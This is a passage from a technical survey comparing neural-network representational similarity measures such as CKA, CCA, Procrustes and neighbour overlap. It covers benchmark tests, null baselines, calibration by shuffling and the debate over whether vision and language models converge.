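The average still needs careful interpretation, because each Pythia feature was matched with the most correlated of about 590,000 Mamba features, and several could share the same match. The pairs with correlations close to 1 were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Most pairs of more complex features had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and features with a best correlation below about 0.2 were mostly impossible to interpret. The researchers also note that autoencoders may miss rare features, which could be the ones that differ most between models.

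Two models may represent the same features along different directions. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares how the directions are arranged relative to each other. The researchers paired features by correlation and made a table for each model, in which each row is one feature's direction in activation space. Then they compared the tables using SVCCA and RSA, which ignore rotations. For middle layers of two Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the features were paired at random. RSA gave only 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs.

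These scores apply to a selected group of features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and kept only pairs whose most strongly activating tokens had a keyword in common. They also dropped features that shared a partner. In most comparisons, this left between 10 and 30 percent of the pairs. The 0.70 therefore describes features that the two models clearly share, and is little evidence about the majority that the filters removed.

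## Which measure recovers similarities and differences known in advance?

Two layers have no agreed true similarity to check a score against, so researchers test measures on cases where they know part of the answer by other means. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of finding such cases. One is to train groups of networks differently, so that two networks from the same group should be more alike than two from different groups. The other is to compare the networks' outputs, assuming that networks with different predictions should also have different activations. In both cases, a measure passes if the pair that should be more alike scores higher, whether the scores are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

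### Finding the same layer in another network

Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA for neural networks in 2019, along with a test for similarity measures. They trained ten small convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they found the layer of another network with the highest similarity score, and counted the match as correct if both layers were in the same position. Each network has nine layers besides the output layer, so guessing would be right about 11 percent of the time.

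They repeated the test with ten Transformers that translated English into German. The encoder, the part of a Transformer that reads the input sentence, had 12 sublayers, so guessing would be right about 8 percent of the time. They recorded activations at four points within each sublayer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and, for the Transformers, the lowest and highest result over the four points.

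| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear predictivity | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
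| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.4 of the median distance | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |

In the convolutional networks, linear CKA almost always identified the right layer, while most versions of CCA were about as accurate as guessing. The mean canonical correlation was far less accurate than guessing, so it must have consistently given particular wrong layers the highest scores. Other cutoffs for SVCCA didn't help. CKA's normalization was essential, since its numerator alone identified the right layer only 22.2 percent of the time. Without normalization, a layer with large activations can get a high score against almost any other layer.

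On Transformers, by contrast, every measure easily beat guessing, and the mean squared canonical correlation was more accurate than linear CKA at three of the four points. Width may be part of the reason, because it varies between layers in the convolutional networks but not in these Transformers. Linear CKA's large lead on the convolutional networks therefore may not hold for other kinds of network.

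The test assumes that layers at the same position serve the same function in every training run. If one network's fourth layer served the same function as another's fifth, the test would count a measure that correctly matched them as wrong. The assumption seems safe for small networks of identical design. The 99.3 percent accuracy is evidence for it, since no measure could match layers by position so reliably if those layers did not correspond.

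### Changes that matter and changes that don't

In 2021, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, borrowed two requirements from statistics. A measure should be sensitive, responding to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, ignoring those that don't. They compared linear CKA, projection-weighted CCA and the normalized Procrustes distance, mostly on BERT, a family of language models. They chose projection-weighted CCA to represent the CCA scores because it did far better than the others.

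The first two checks were informal. The specificity check used five pairs of 12-layer BERT models that differed only in their random starts. A layer should be closer to its counterpart in the other model than to distant layers of its own model. Under projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 was farther from the other model's layer 7 than from any layer of its own model. Under CKA, it was closer to the other model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. Procrustes distance performed between these two measures and could separate layers once they were four or five apart.

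To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear probe on the rest to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted the deletion as detectable once the distance between the original and reduced layers exceeded the usual distance between models with different random starts. In BERT's last layer, the probe was 80 percent accurate before any deletion, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

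| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The formulas for CKA and the Procrustes angle θ show why CKA reacts so late. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the layer's squared singular values, largest first, and suppose that k components remain. These components are identical in both versions of the layer, so the formulas reduce to

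CKA = √((λ₁² + … + λₖ²) / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …))

cos θ = √((λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …))

In a layer with one component of variance 50 and 50 components of variance 1, deleting the 50 small components removes half of the total variance. This lowers the cosine of the Procrustes angle to 0.71, but CKA only to 0.99.

Both checks rely on intuitions about which changes matter, so Ding and colleagues then used accuracy on a task to measure which ones do. From a set of layers, they chose the most accurate as the reference. For every other layer, they computed how far its accuracy fell below the reference's and its distance from the reference. The rank correlation between these two lists is 1 if both put the layers in the same order, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

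| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start, BERT | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Layer and random start, BERT | Probe: film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and random start, BERT | Probe: film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning only, BERT | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
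| Pretraining and fine-tuning, BERT | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning, BERT | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Layer and random start, image classifier | Probe: CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Random start, image classifier | Corrupted photographs | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

The dashes mark tests with more neurons than images, where CCA does not work. In the six language tests, CKA did best when the layers differed in depth, and projection-weighted CCA did best when they lacked small components or differed only in fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). The Procrustes distance led only once but never came last. It had the highest average over the language tests by a small margin, with 0.580 against 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for projection-weighted CCA.

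The fine-tuning test used 100 models that started from the same pretrained BERT. They were about equally good at judging whether one ordinary sentence follows from another. On misleading pairs, in which one sentence reuses the other's words but doesn't follow from it, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. The distances between the models' activations partly predicted these differences, even though the activations came only from ordinary sentences. Some of the variation between random seeds therefore reflects real differences in behaviour, which undermines the first informal check. Projection-weighted CCA failed that check because it was sensitive to random starts, but a similar sensitivity helped it in this test.

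No measure did well when pretraining varied too, or when the task was to recognize corrupted photographs. The accuracies varied less in these tests, so there may have been little to predict. A measure is unlikely to reach a correlation of 1 in any test, because a distance reflects all differences between two layers, and the difference in accuracy is only one of them. Two layers can also have equal accuracy but lead to different mistakes, and this method then penalizes a measure for placing them far apart.

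### Recognizing a hidden architecture

Neuroscientists compare artificial networks with brain recordings and often treat the highest-scoring network as the best model of the brain. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this reasoning in *System Identification of Neural Systems* by using an artificial network as the target instead of a brain. The candidates were three convolutional networks, a recurrent network (CORnet-S, which feeds its activations back into itself), a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which mixes information between image patches without convolution or attention. One candidate always had the same architecture as the target, usually with different random initial weights, so a reliable measure should give it the highest score.

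The researchers used 3,200 images of synthetic objects and 3,000 neurons from each target layer. With ridge regression, the right architecture scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of three targets. Some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, matched the recurrent network CORnet-S best, so anyone relying on the score would have wrongly concluded that the target was recurrent. CKA ranked the right architecture first for all the targets tested, though some others scored nearly as high. The gap was clearer when the researchers included all of the target's neurons, which is rarely possible with a brain.

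The images mattered as well. Han and colleagues measured how far the right candidate stood out with

identifiability = (score of the right candidate − average score of the others) / (their sum)

It was higher for realistic images than for pictures of texture and noise, even in early layers. But the texture set had only 135 images, while the others had at least 3,000, so the number of images could explain part of the difference.

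A scientist studying the brain wouldn't have an exact copy of it among the candidate models and might only want to know whether it works more like a convolutional network or a transformer. For this question, the researchers compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three new targets, leaving out the targets' own architectures. The next table counts the layers where the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

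| Hidden target | Layers | No clear difference, CKA | No clear difference, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 24 | 7 | 1 |

CKA failed to separate the groups in 15 of the 54 layers and regression failed in 10, so CKA no longer had the advantage it showed in the first experiment. Even where the averages differed, the scores of individual networks overlapped a lot, so a researcher with only a few candidates could easily choose the wrong type.

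The measures may be accurate despite these failures. Networks trained on the same photographs may develop similar activations whatever their architecture, and a high similarity score would then be correct. The study shows that one can't infer an architecture from a high score, but it doesn't show that the score is wrong.

### Separating families of networks

Wu and colleagues used architecture and training method as the known answer. They divided 35 vision models into six families: convolutional networks and transformers, each trained with or without labels, plus two hybrid designs called ConvNeXt and Swin. All had learned from the same ImageNet photographs, so differences in training data could not explain the results. The researchers compared the models' last hidden layers and calculated how well each measure separated two families:

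d′ = (mean similarity within families − mean similarity between them) / √(½ · (variance within + variance between))

A d′ of 0 means no separation, and a d′ of 4 means that the two averages are four typical standard deviations apart.

| Measure | Average d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 1.55 |
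| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Measures that fit a map from one layer to the other separated model families less well as the map became more flexible, from soft matching to Procrustes to linear predictivity. A flexible map can remove differences between families before the score is computed.

RSA's advantage over soft matching depends on the statistic. RSA was only slightly ahead on d′, but it scored 0.56 to soft matching's 0.30 on the silhouette score, which compares each model's average distance to its own family with its distance to another. The general pattern also appeared in brain scans of four people, where the measures had to match the same visual region across people and separate different regions. The researchers left SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA out of the brain comparison because the scans had so many voxels relative to the 1,000 images that both scores were inflated.

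Combining the measures with similarity network fusion raised d′ to 12.42. This method builds one graph per measure, linking similar models, and then repeatedly updates each graph from the others. The updates strengthen links that several measures support, but they also pull each model towards its neighbours, so some of the gain may come from tightening clusters.

The combined score's groupings didn't fully match the families. Self-supervised models (those trained without labels) formed one cluster, whether they were convolutional networks or transformers. Self-supervised ResNets were closer to self-supervised transformers than to ResNets trained with labels. The six families are therefore only one reasonable way to divide the models, and a measure with a low d′ may reflect similarities between models in different families. Wu and colleagues also leave open whether the CCA measures are weak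 or the information they compare really is more alike across families.

Seven years earlier, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) had treated separation by architecture as a problem. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks, using four architectures, two activation functions (ReLU and tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve), three sizes, four strengths of weight penalty and 30 random seeds. In the first task, each network received three streams of signals and had to remember whether the last signal in each stream was 1 or −1. In the second, it had to produce a wave of a given frequency. In the third, it had to add up one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other. Networks with nearly every combination of settings learned their task well.

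SVCCA nevertheless grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar groupings. To test whether the networks also solved the tasks differently, the researchers looked for fixed points, states that a recurrent network stays in while its input is constant. In the memory task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered values. Unstable points between them directed the network from one memory to another when a new signal arrived. For each network, the researchers graphed these points and the transitions between them. The graphs were much more alike across architectures than the activations were.

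The agreement wasn't complete. In the adding task, the arrangement of fixed points still differed by activation function, and the comparison left out the less than 10 percent of networks that had an unusual number of fixed points. The study also found that, in one comparison on the adding task, two untrained networks had higher SVCCA scores with a trained tanh network than a trained ReLU network did. Only the trained networks could do the task, so the scores reflected something other than ability.

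Grouping these recurrent networks by architecture would count as a success by Wu and colleagues' standard, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues took it as a reason not to infer shared computation from geometry. The scores may have been accurate in both studies, since networks with different geometry can still solve a task by the same steps.

### Six tests for 24 measures

The *ReSi* benchmark covers more measures and kinds of data than any of these studies. Klabunde and colleagues tested 24 measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (such as citation networks, where each article is a point linked to others). They mostly compared last hidden layers.

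| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Networks with less equal accuracy have less similar activations |
| Outputs | Networks that disagree more on individual inputs have less similar activations |
| Random labels | Networks that memorized random labels differ from those that learned correct ones |
| Shortcuts | Networks trained with a reliable artificial cue differ from those trained with an unreliable one |
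| Augmentation | Networks trained on more heavily altered inputs differ from those trained on ordinary ones |
| Layer order | Layers farther apart in a network are less similar |

For the shortcut test, the researchers attached cues at random to the inputs used for the comparison. A network that relies on the cue responds to it even when the cue indicates the wrong class. Assigning the cues at random avoids the problem that coloured pixels caused in the stitching experiments.

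The next table shows results for the image classifier ResNet18, trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The columns for accuracy, outputs and layer order contain rank correlations. The other three contain the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pair of networks from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. With five groups of five networks, random guessing would give about 0.17.

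| Measure | Accuracy | Outputs | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| SVCCA | 0.29 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Procrustes, normalized | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| One-to-one matching | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
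| Linear CKA | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Jaccard similarity | −0.11 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

Jaccard similarity compares each sample's nearest neighbours in the two layers. If a photograph has ten nearest neighbours in each layer and five are the same, the two sets contain 15 different photographs in total, and the similarity is 5/15 ≈ 0.33. The score is the average over all samples.

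Linear CKA's apparent lead here doesn't carry over to all image classifiers. Over all tests and vision models, Jaccard similarity ranked first and linear CKA eighth. CKA ranked first for language and eleventh for graphs, where measures based on neighbours did well. Even for language, CKA scored only 0.38 on the shortcut test with BERT models trained on film reviews, against 0.64 for Jaccard similarity. Projection-weighted CCA ordered the layers of BERT almost perfectly, with a correlation of 1.00, but its correlation on ResNet18 was only 0.11.

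Small choices within a measure can matter as much as the choice between measures. The benchmark includes the Procrustes distance with and without normalization, which divides each layer's activations by their overall size. For the same BERT models, the normalized version scored 0.49 on the random-label test and the unnormalized version scored 0.86. Training on random labels probably changed the overall size of the activations, a difference that normalization removes. But on the output test for a graph network, the normalized version had a correlation of 0.63 and the unnormalized version −0.18.

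The first two tests use networks that differ only in their random seeds, so they show how well a measure ranks small differences. The group tests rely on different training producing different activations. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the groups behaved as intended, but note that networks with identical behaviour can still differ internally, which could affect the scores.

### How the choice of test favours a measure

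Linear CKA does well when the known difference affects the directions with the most variance, as it usually does between distant layers or different architectures. Deleting low-variance components doesn't affect those directions, and in that test CKA did worse than projection-weighted CCA, which gives low-variance directions more weight. Ding and colleagues suggest that CKA also tracked accuracy less well on the misleading sentence pairs because it barely changes when low-variance directions change moderately, although they didn't test this directly.

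Who designs the test may also matter. CKA's most impressive result comes from the paper that introduced it to the field, on networks where the CCA measures hardly worked. In later tests by other researchers, CKA had a smaller lead or none. The first test may still have been fair, but a new measure's success is weaker evidence when the people who proposed the measure also designed the test.

Some results recur despite these differences. The CCA measures were weak at matching convolutional layers and at separating vision models, and as a group they ranked below the geometric measures in *ReSi*. They did well mostly with Transformers and in tests where small directions mattered. The Procrustes distance rarely came first or did badly, and in *ReSi* it was consistently in the top half. Neuron matching has had fewer tests. Soft matching came close to CKA at separating vision models, while one-to-one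 matching had trouble with the order of ResNet18's layers.

Even within a single benchmark, the best measure depends on the test. In *ReSi*, CKA ranked first for language models over all six tests. If agreement with the networks' outputs is the only criterion, Klabunde and colleagues recommend distance correlation for language models, Jaccard similarity for vision models and RSA for graph networks. Distance correlation is related to CKA and starts from distances between samples.

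## How much of a score comes from sample size, width or a few points?

A CKA of 0.3 may reflect a real similarity between two layers, or it may be what two unrelated layers of the same size would score. The average score for unrelated layers, called the null baseline, is rarely zero and depends on how many samples and neurons the comparison uses.

### Two unrelated layers

Suppose X and Y each have 512 neurons and 1,024 samples, with every activation drawn independently from a normal distribution. The scores below are calculated for this case, not measured on real networks.

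The correlation between two unrelated neurons varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.031 here. Each neuron of X has 512 possible partners in Y. The largest of 512 such correlations is usually about three standard deviations above the mean, so a neuron's best partner has a correlation of about 0.1.

For CCA, centering leaves 1,023 directions among the samples, and the neurons of X span 512 of them. A random column of length 1 has on average 512/1,023 of its squared length inside that span. The orthonormal basis of Y consists of such columns, so the mean squared canonical correlation is

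R²CCA ≈ p/(n − 1) = 512/1,023 = 0.50

For CKA, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that the squared covariances between unrelated layers with unit-variance neurons add up to p1·p2/(n − 1) on average. The numerator ‖XᵀY‖² therefore averages (n − 1)p² for layers of equal width. Each squared length in the denominator averages (n − 1)p(n + p), which gives

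CKA ≈ p/(n + p) = 512/1,536 = 0.33

A linear probe trained on X can also seem to succeed when each sample's yes-or-no label is random. If the probe has no constant term, a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the probability that some set of weights classifies every training sample correctly. It equals the probability of getting fewer than p heads in n − 1 fair coin tosses. Here that is fewer than 512 heads in 1,023 tosses, which has a probability of exactly one half. On new samples, the same probe would be right only half the time.

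The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of samples, with 512 neurons in each layer.

| Samples | Best partner of a neuron | R²CCA | Linear CKA | Chance that a probe fits random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.46 | almost 1 |
| 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | almost 0 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | almost 0 |

With 513 or fewer samples, R²CCA would be 1 for any two such layers, by the theorem on layers with as many neurons as samples.

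In real layers, a few directions usually hold most of the variance, which lowers the baseline of CKA but not that of CCA. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components, the participation ratio

R = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

is roughly the number of directions that hold most of the variance. The CKA baseline for two layers with the same R is about R/(n + R). If R is 20 for both 512-neuron layers, CKA falls from 0.33 to 0.02, while R²CCA stays at 0.50.

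Width still affects scores in practice. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of different widths from the same family, always on 1,024 images. The score that unrelated layers would rarely exceed rose with the models' combined width (correlation 0.88).

### More samples and held-out samples

The simplest remedy is to use more samples. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared vision models on 500 random subsets of ImageNet and found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images per subset. CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel still varied slightly more with 30,000, because it depends on each image's close neighbours. Stable scores can still be too high, since the baseline is about the same in every subset. With 1,024 neurons of equal variance and 10,000 images, the baseline would be 0.09.

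When a method fits weights, researchers can score the fit on held-out samples. A linear regression from Y to X, fitted on four fifths of the 1,024 samples, would explain about 63 percent of the variance in those samples, but its R² on the remaining fifth would average about −1.7. A negative R² means that the predictions are worse than always guessing the mean, which happens here because the fitted weights contribute only noise. Researchers can test CCA the same way, by finding the canonical directions on one part of the data and measuring their correlations on the rest. They can also use held-out samples to check whether a probe has memorized its labels, and control tasks are a further check.

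### Debiased CKA

CKA has no fitted weights, so its bias needs a different correction. The bias comes mainly from the diagonals of the two Gram matrices, where the products of matching entries are always positive, even for unrelated layers. In the 512-neuron example, these products average about 512², while the off-diagonal products average almost 0. The 1,024 diagonal entries, out of more than a million, therefore produce almost the whole baseline.

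Song and colleagues published an estimator in 2012 that leaves out the diagonal. Let K and L be the two Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and let kₛ and lₛ be the sums of their rows. The estimate is

H(K, L) = [Σₛₜ KₛₜLₛₜ + (Σₛkₛ)(Σₛlₛ)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2/(n − 2)) Σₛkₛlₛ] / (n(n − 3))

The second and third terms replace the usual centering, which would put some of the bias back. Debiased CKA is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K)·H(L, L)). In 2024, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe proposed using a debiased CKA to compare brains and artificial networks.

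Debiased CKA averages close to 0 for unrelated layers, so it is sometimes negative, and it is unreliable with very few samples. For the cat-and-dog layer and the invented layer Y from the earlier sections, ordinary CKA is 0.41 and debiased CKA is −0.69. This example has only four samples, so neither value is a reliable guide to how two networks would compare on a full dataset.

### When only some neurons are recorded

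Too few samples make CKA and CCA too high, but too few neurons can make them too low. Having too few neurons is a common problem in neuroscience, because experiments record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) studies how much this lowers the measured similarity.

They treat each recorded neuron as a random mixture of the whole population and keep the stimuli fixed. With N recorded neurons, and a fully observed network on the other side of the comparison, this assumption gives approximately

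CKA with N neurons = CKA with the whole population · √(N/(N + R + 1))

where R is the population's participation ratio. If R is 100 and the true CKA is 0.6, the score would be about 0.24 with 20 neurons, 0.42 with 100 and 0.57 with 1,000.

The loss occurs because a small sample of neurons distorts the population's principal components. A component with much more variance than the rest stays recognizable. A component whose variance is below a threshold, which depends on the ratio of stimuli to neurons, mixes with the others and keeps almost none of its original direction. Kang and colleagues predicted this distortion for activations from a layer of a ResNet18 image classifier, and their predictions matched what they found when they sampled neurons from that layer.

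Their correction reverses the calculation in three steps. It first estimates the population's variances, assuming they follow a power law. It then uses these variances to compute how strongly each recorded component should overlap with each population component. Finally, it searches for the values between 0 and 1 for the overlaps between the whole population and the network that would best explain the observed overlaps. This recovers the strongest components but not the weak ones, whose directions the sample no longer contains.

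The researchers also report severe underestimation in recordings from the visual cortex of primates. Nobody knows the similarity of the full population in these recordings, so the corrected value depends on the power law being right. Electrodes also record individual neurons instead of random mixtures of them. The method keeps the stimuli fixed, so it doesn't remove any inflation from having too few stimuli.

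### Shuffling which sample goes with which

Each measure needs its own formula for the baseline, and these formulas require assumptions about the activations. Gröger and colleagues instead estimate the baseline by shuffling the rows of Y, so that the activations for one photograph in X are paired with those for another photograph in Y. Shuffling preserves each layer's width, variances and distances between samples, and removes only the match between the two layers' rows.

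The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the score s for the correctly paired layers.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y at random and compute the score again. Repeat this K times, for example 200.
3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including s, and take the one at the 95 percent position as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st from the bottom.
4. For a measure with a maximum of 1, report

calibrated score = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

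Calibration leaves a perfect score at 1 and sets any score up to the threshold to 0. The shuffles also give a p-value, (1 + the number of shuffled scores that are at least s)/(K + 1). For unrelated layers, the calibrated score exceeds 0 at most 5 percent of the time.

As an example, suppose X and Y have 512 neurons and 1,024 samples as before, but each neuron of X now has a correlation of 0.5 with one neuron of Y. With unlimited samples, linear CKA would be 0.5² = 0.25. With 1,024 samples, it is about

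(0.25n + p)/(n + p) = (256 + 512)/1,536 = 0.50

Shuffled scores hardly vary here, so τ is about 0.335, and the calibrated score is (0.50 − 0.335)/0.665 = 0.25. Calibration recovers the true value in this simple case. Without it, wider layers would appear more similar, because CKA approaches 1 as width grows with the number of samples fixed. Gröger and colleagues prove this limit for any correlation between 0 and 1.

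In tests with 1,024 samples, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. Shuffling also works for measures that have no known correction. It takes little compute for measures based on Gram matrices, because each shuffle only rearranges a matrix that has already been computed. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card. CCA and Procrustes distance, however, need a new decomposition for every shuffle.

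The guarantee holds only if the samples are interchangeable. If a dataset contains ten photographs of each object, the researcher has to keep each object's photographs together when shuffling.

### Taking the best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. Even if the networks are unrelated, the highest of 1,600 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

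Even when each pair of layers is calibrated separately, comparing many pairs makes a false positive more likely. If each of 144 independent pairs has a 5 percent chance of exceeding its threshold, at least one almost certainly will. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real risk is smaller, but it still grows with depth. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply the same shuffle to all layers of one network, recompute the score for every pair and keep only the maximum. They repeat this to get a threshold for the maximum. In simulations with 2 to 128 unrelated layers per network, the highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers, but the calibrated maximum did not.

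Taking the highest score from a search of 144 unrelated pairs of the 512-neuron layers would add less than 0.01, because the scores of such pairs have a standard deviation of only about 0.001. The search adds more when there are few samples, or when layers have different baselines and the highest score tends to come from a pair with a high baseline.

### Do larger vision and language models converge?

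These corrections matter for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rose with the language models' performance. But more capable models are usually also wider and deeper, which could account for some of the rise.

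Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, each paired with a text. They ran 17 vision models on the pictures and 12 language models on the texts, which gave 204 pairs of models. The widest layers had eight times as many neurons as there were samples. They took the highest score over all layers for each pair of models and calculated how strongly these scores correlated with the language models' capability.

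| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The last measure is the share of each sample's ten nearest neighbours that the two layers have in common, and it is closely related to Jaccard similarity. Two random sets of ten rarely overlap, so the null baseline is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, at any width. Calibration therefore barely changes the score.

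After calibration, all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance by both CKA and neighbour overlap, but the trend with capability weakened. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which samples are close to each other, but find little evidence that their overall geometry converges. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Comparisons of video and language models gave the same pattern.

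A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a much weaker one, and its size depends on which models are included. On the 48 pairs with DINOv2 vision models, the RV coefficient (an older name for linear CKA) fell from 0.92 to 0.31. Debiasing alone left a correlation of 0.65, so the bias of single layer pairs can't have been the only cause of the raw trend.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores how far apart the neighbours are, while CKA covers the whole dataset and depends on the sizes of the dot products. To separate the two, they tested the same 204 pairs with an added measure that covers the whole dataset but ignores the sizes of the distances. For each layer, they built a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects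 all samples. With 1,024 samples, each tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both trees.

After calibration, this score also generally rose with model size. Across the 204 pairs, its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. The researchers then required the distances to agree as well, by giving each shared neighbour or link the weight

exp(−|log dX − log dY| / t)

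where dX and dY are its lengths in the two layers after rescaling, and a smaller t is stricter. With t = 0.1, a 10 percent difference in length reduces the weight to 0.39.

| t | Neighbour overlap that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a stricter rule can only lower the weights. More importantly, the increase with model size also flattened for both measures. You et al. conclude that models converge on which samples are related, both locally and across the whole dataset, but much less on the distances between them.

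However, the tree is a doubtful measure of global structure, because a minimum spanning tree always links each sample to its nearest neighbour. At least 512 of the 1,023 links are therefore nearest-neighbour links, which could explain much of the 0.968. Still, in both studies neighbours match better than distances do.

### A few samples can decide the score

Calibration takes the dataset as given, but some samples can influence CKA far more than others. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, show this by copying a layer and moving part of the copy. Some samples, the set S, stay where they are. The activations x of every other sample become x + cv, where v is a direction of length 1 and c is the distance moved. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

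(ρ/(1 − ρ)) · (‖mean of S‖² / mean of ‖x‖²) · √R

where ρ is the share of samples in S and R is the participation ratio of the original layer. The direction v doesn't appear in the formula. Once the shift is large enough, the copy's Gram matrix records little except which samples moved, and the formula measures how well that split matches the original geometry.

If the dog and the lorry in the cat-and-dog layer move by (−10, 10) while the cat and the car stay in place, the dog goes from (1, 3) to (−9, 13) and the lorry from (−3, −1) to (−13, 9). CKA with the original layer falls to 0.35, and would approach 0.24 if they moved further. But the shift doesn't change the sum of each input's two activations, so the same animal-vehicle probe still makes no errors.

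Davari and colleagues prove this more generally. If a linear classifier separates S from the other samples, one can choose v so that the same classifier still separates them with the same margin, however far the samples move. The shift also has no effect on a later layer whose weights are perpendicular to v. CCA changes little, because weighted sums of neurons whose weights are perpendicular to v stay the same, so only one canonical correlation can fall below 1. The effect on neuron matching depends on v. If v lies along one neuron, all the others still match perfectly, but if v involves every neuron, they may all match less well.

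Moving a single sample can change a score substantially. The next table gives calculated scores for layers with 10,000 samples and 20 directions of equal variance. The sample moves at right angles to its original activations, and the distance is in multiples of a typical sample's length.

| Distance moved | Original and copy with one sample moved | Two unrelated layers, same sample moved in both |
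|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.87 |

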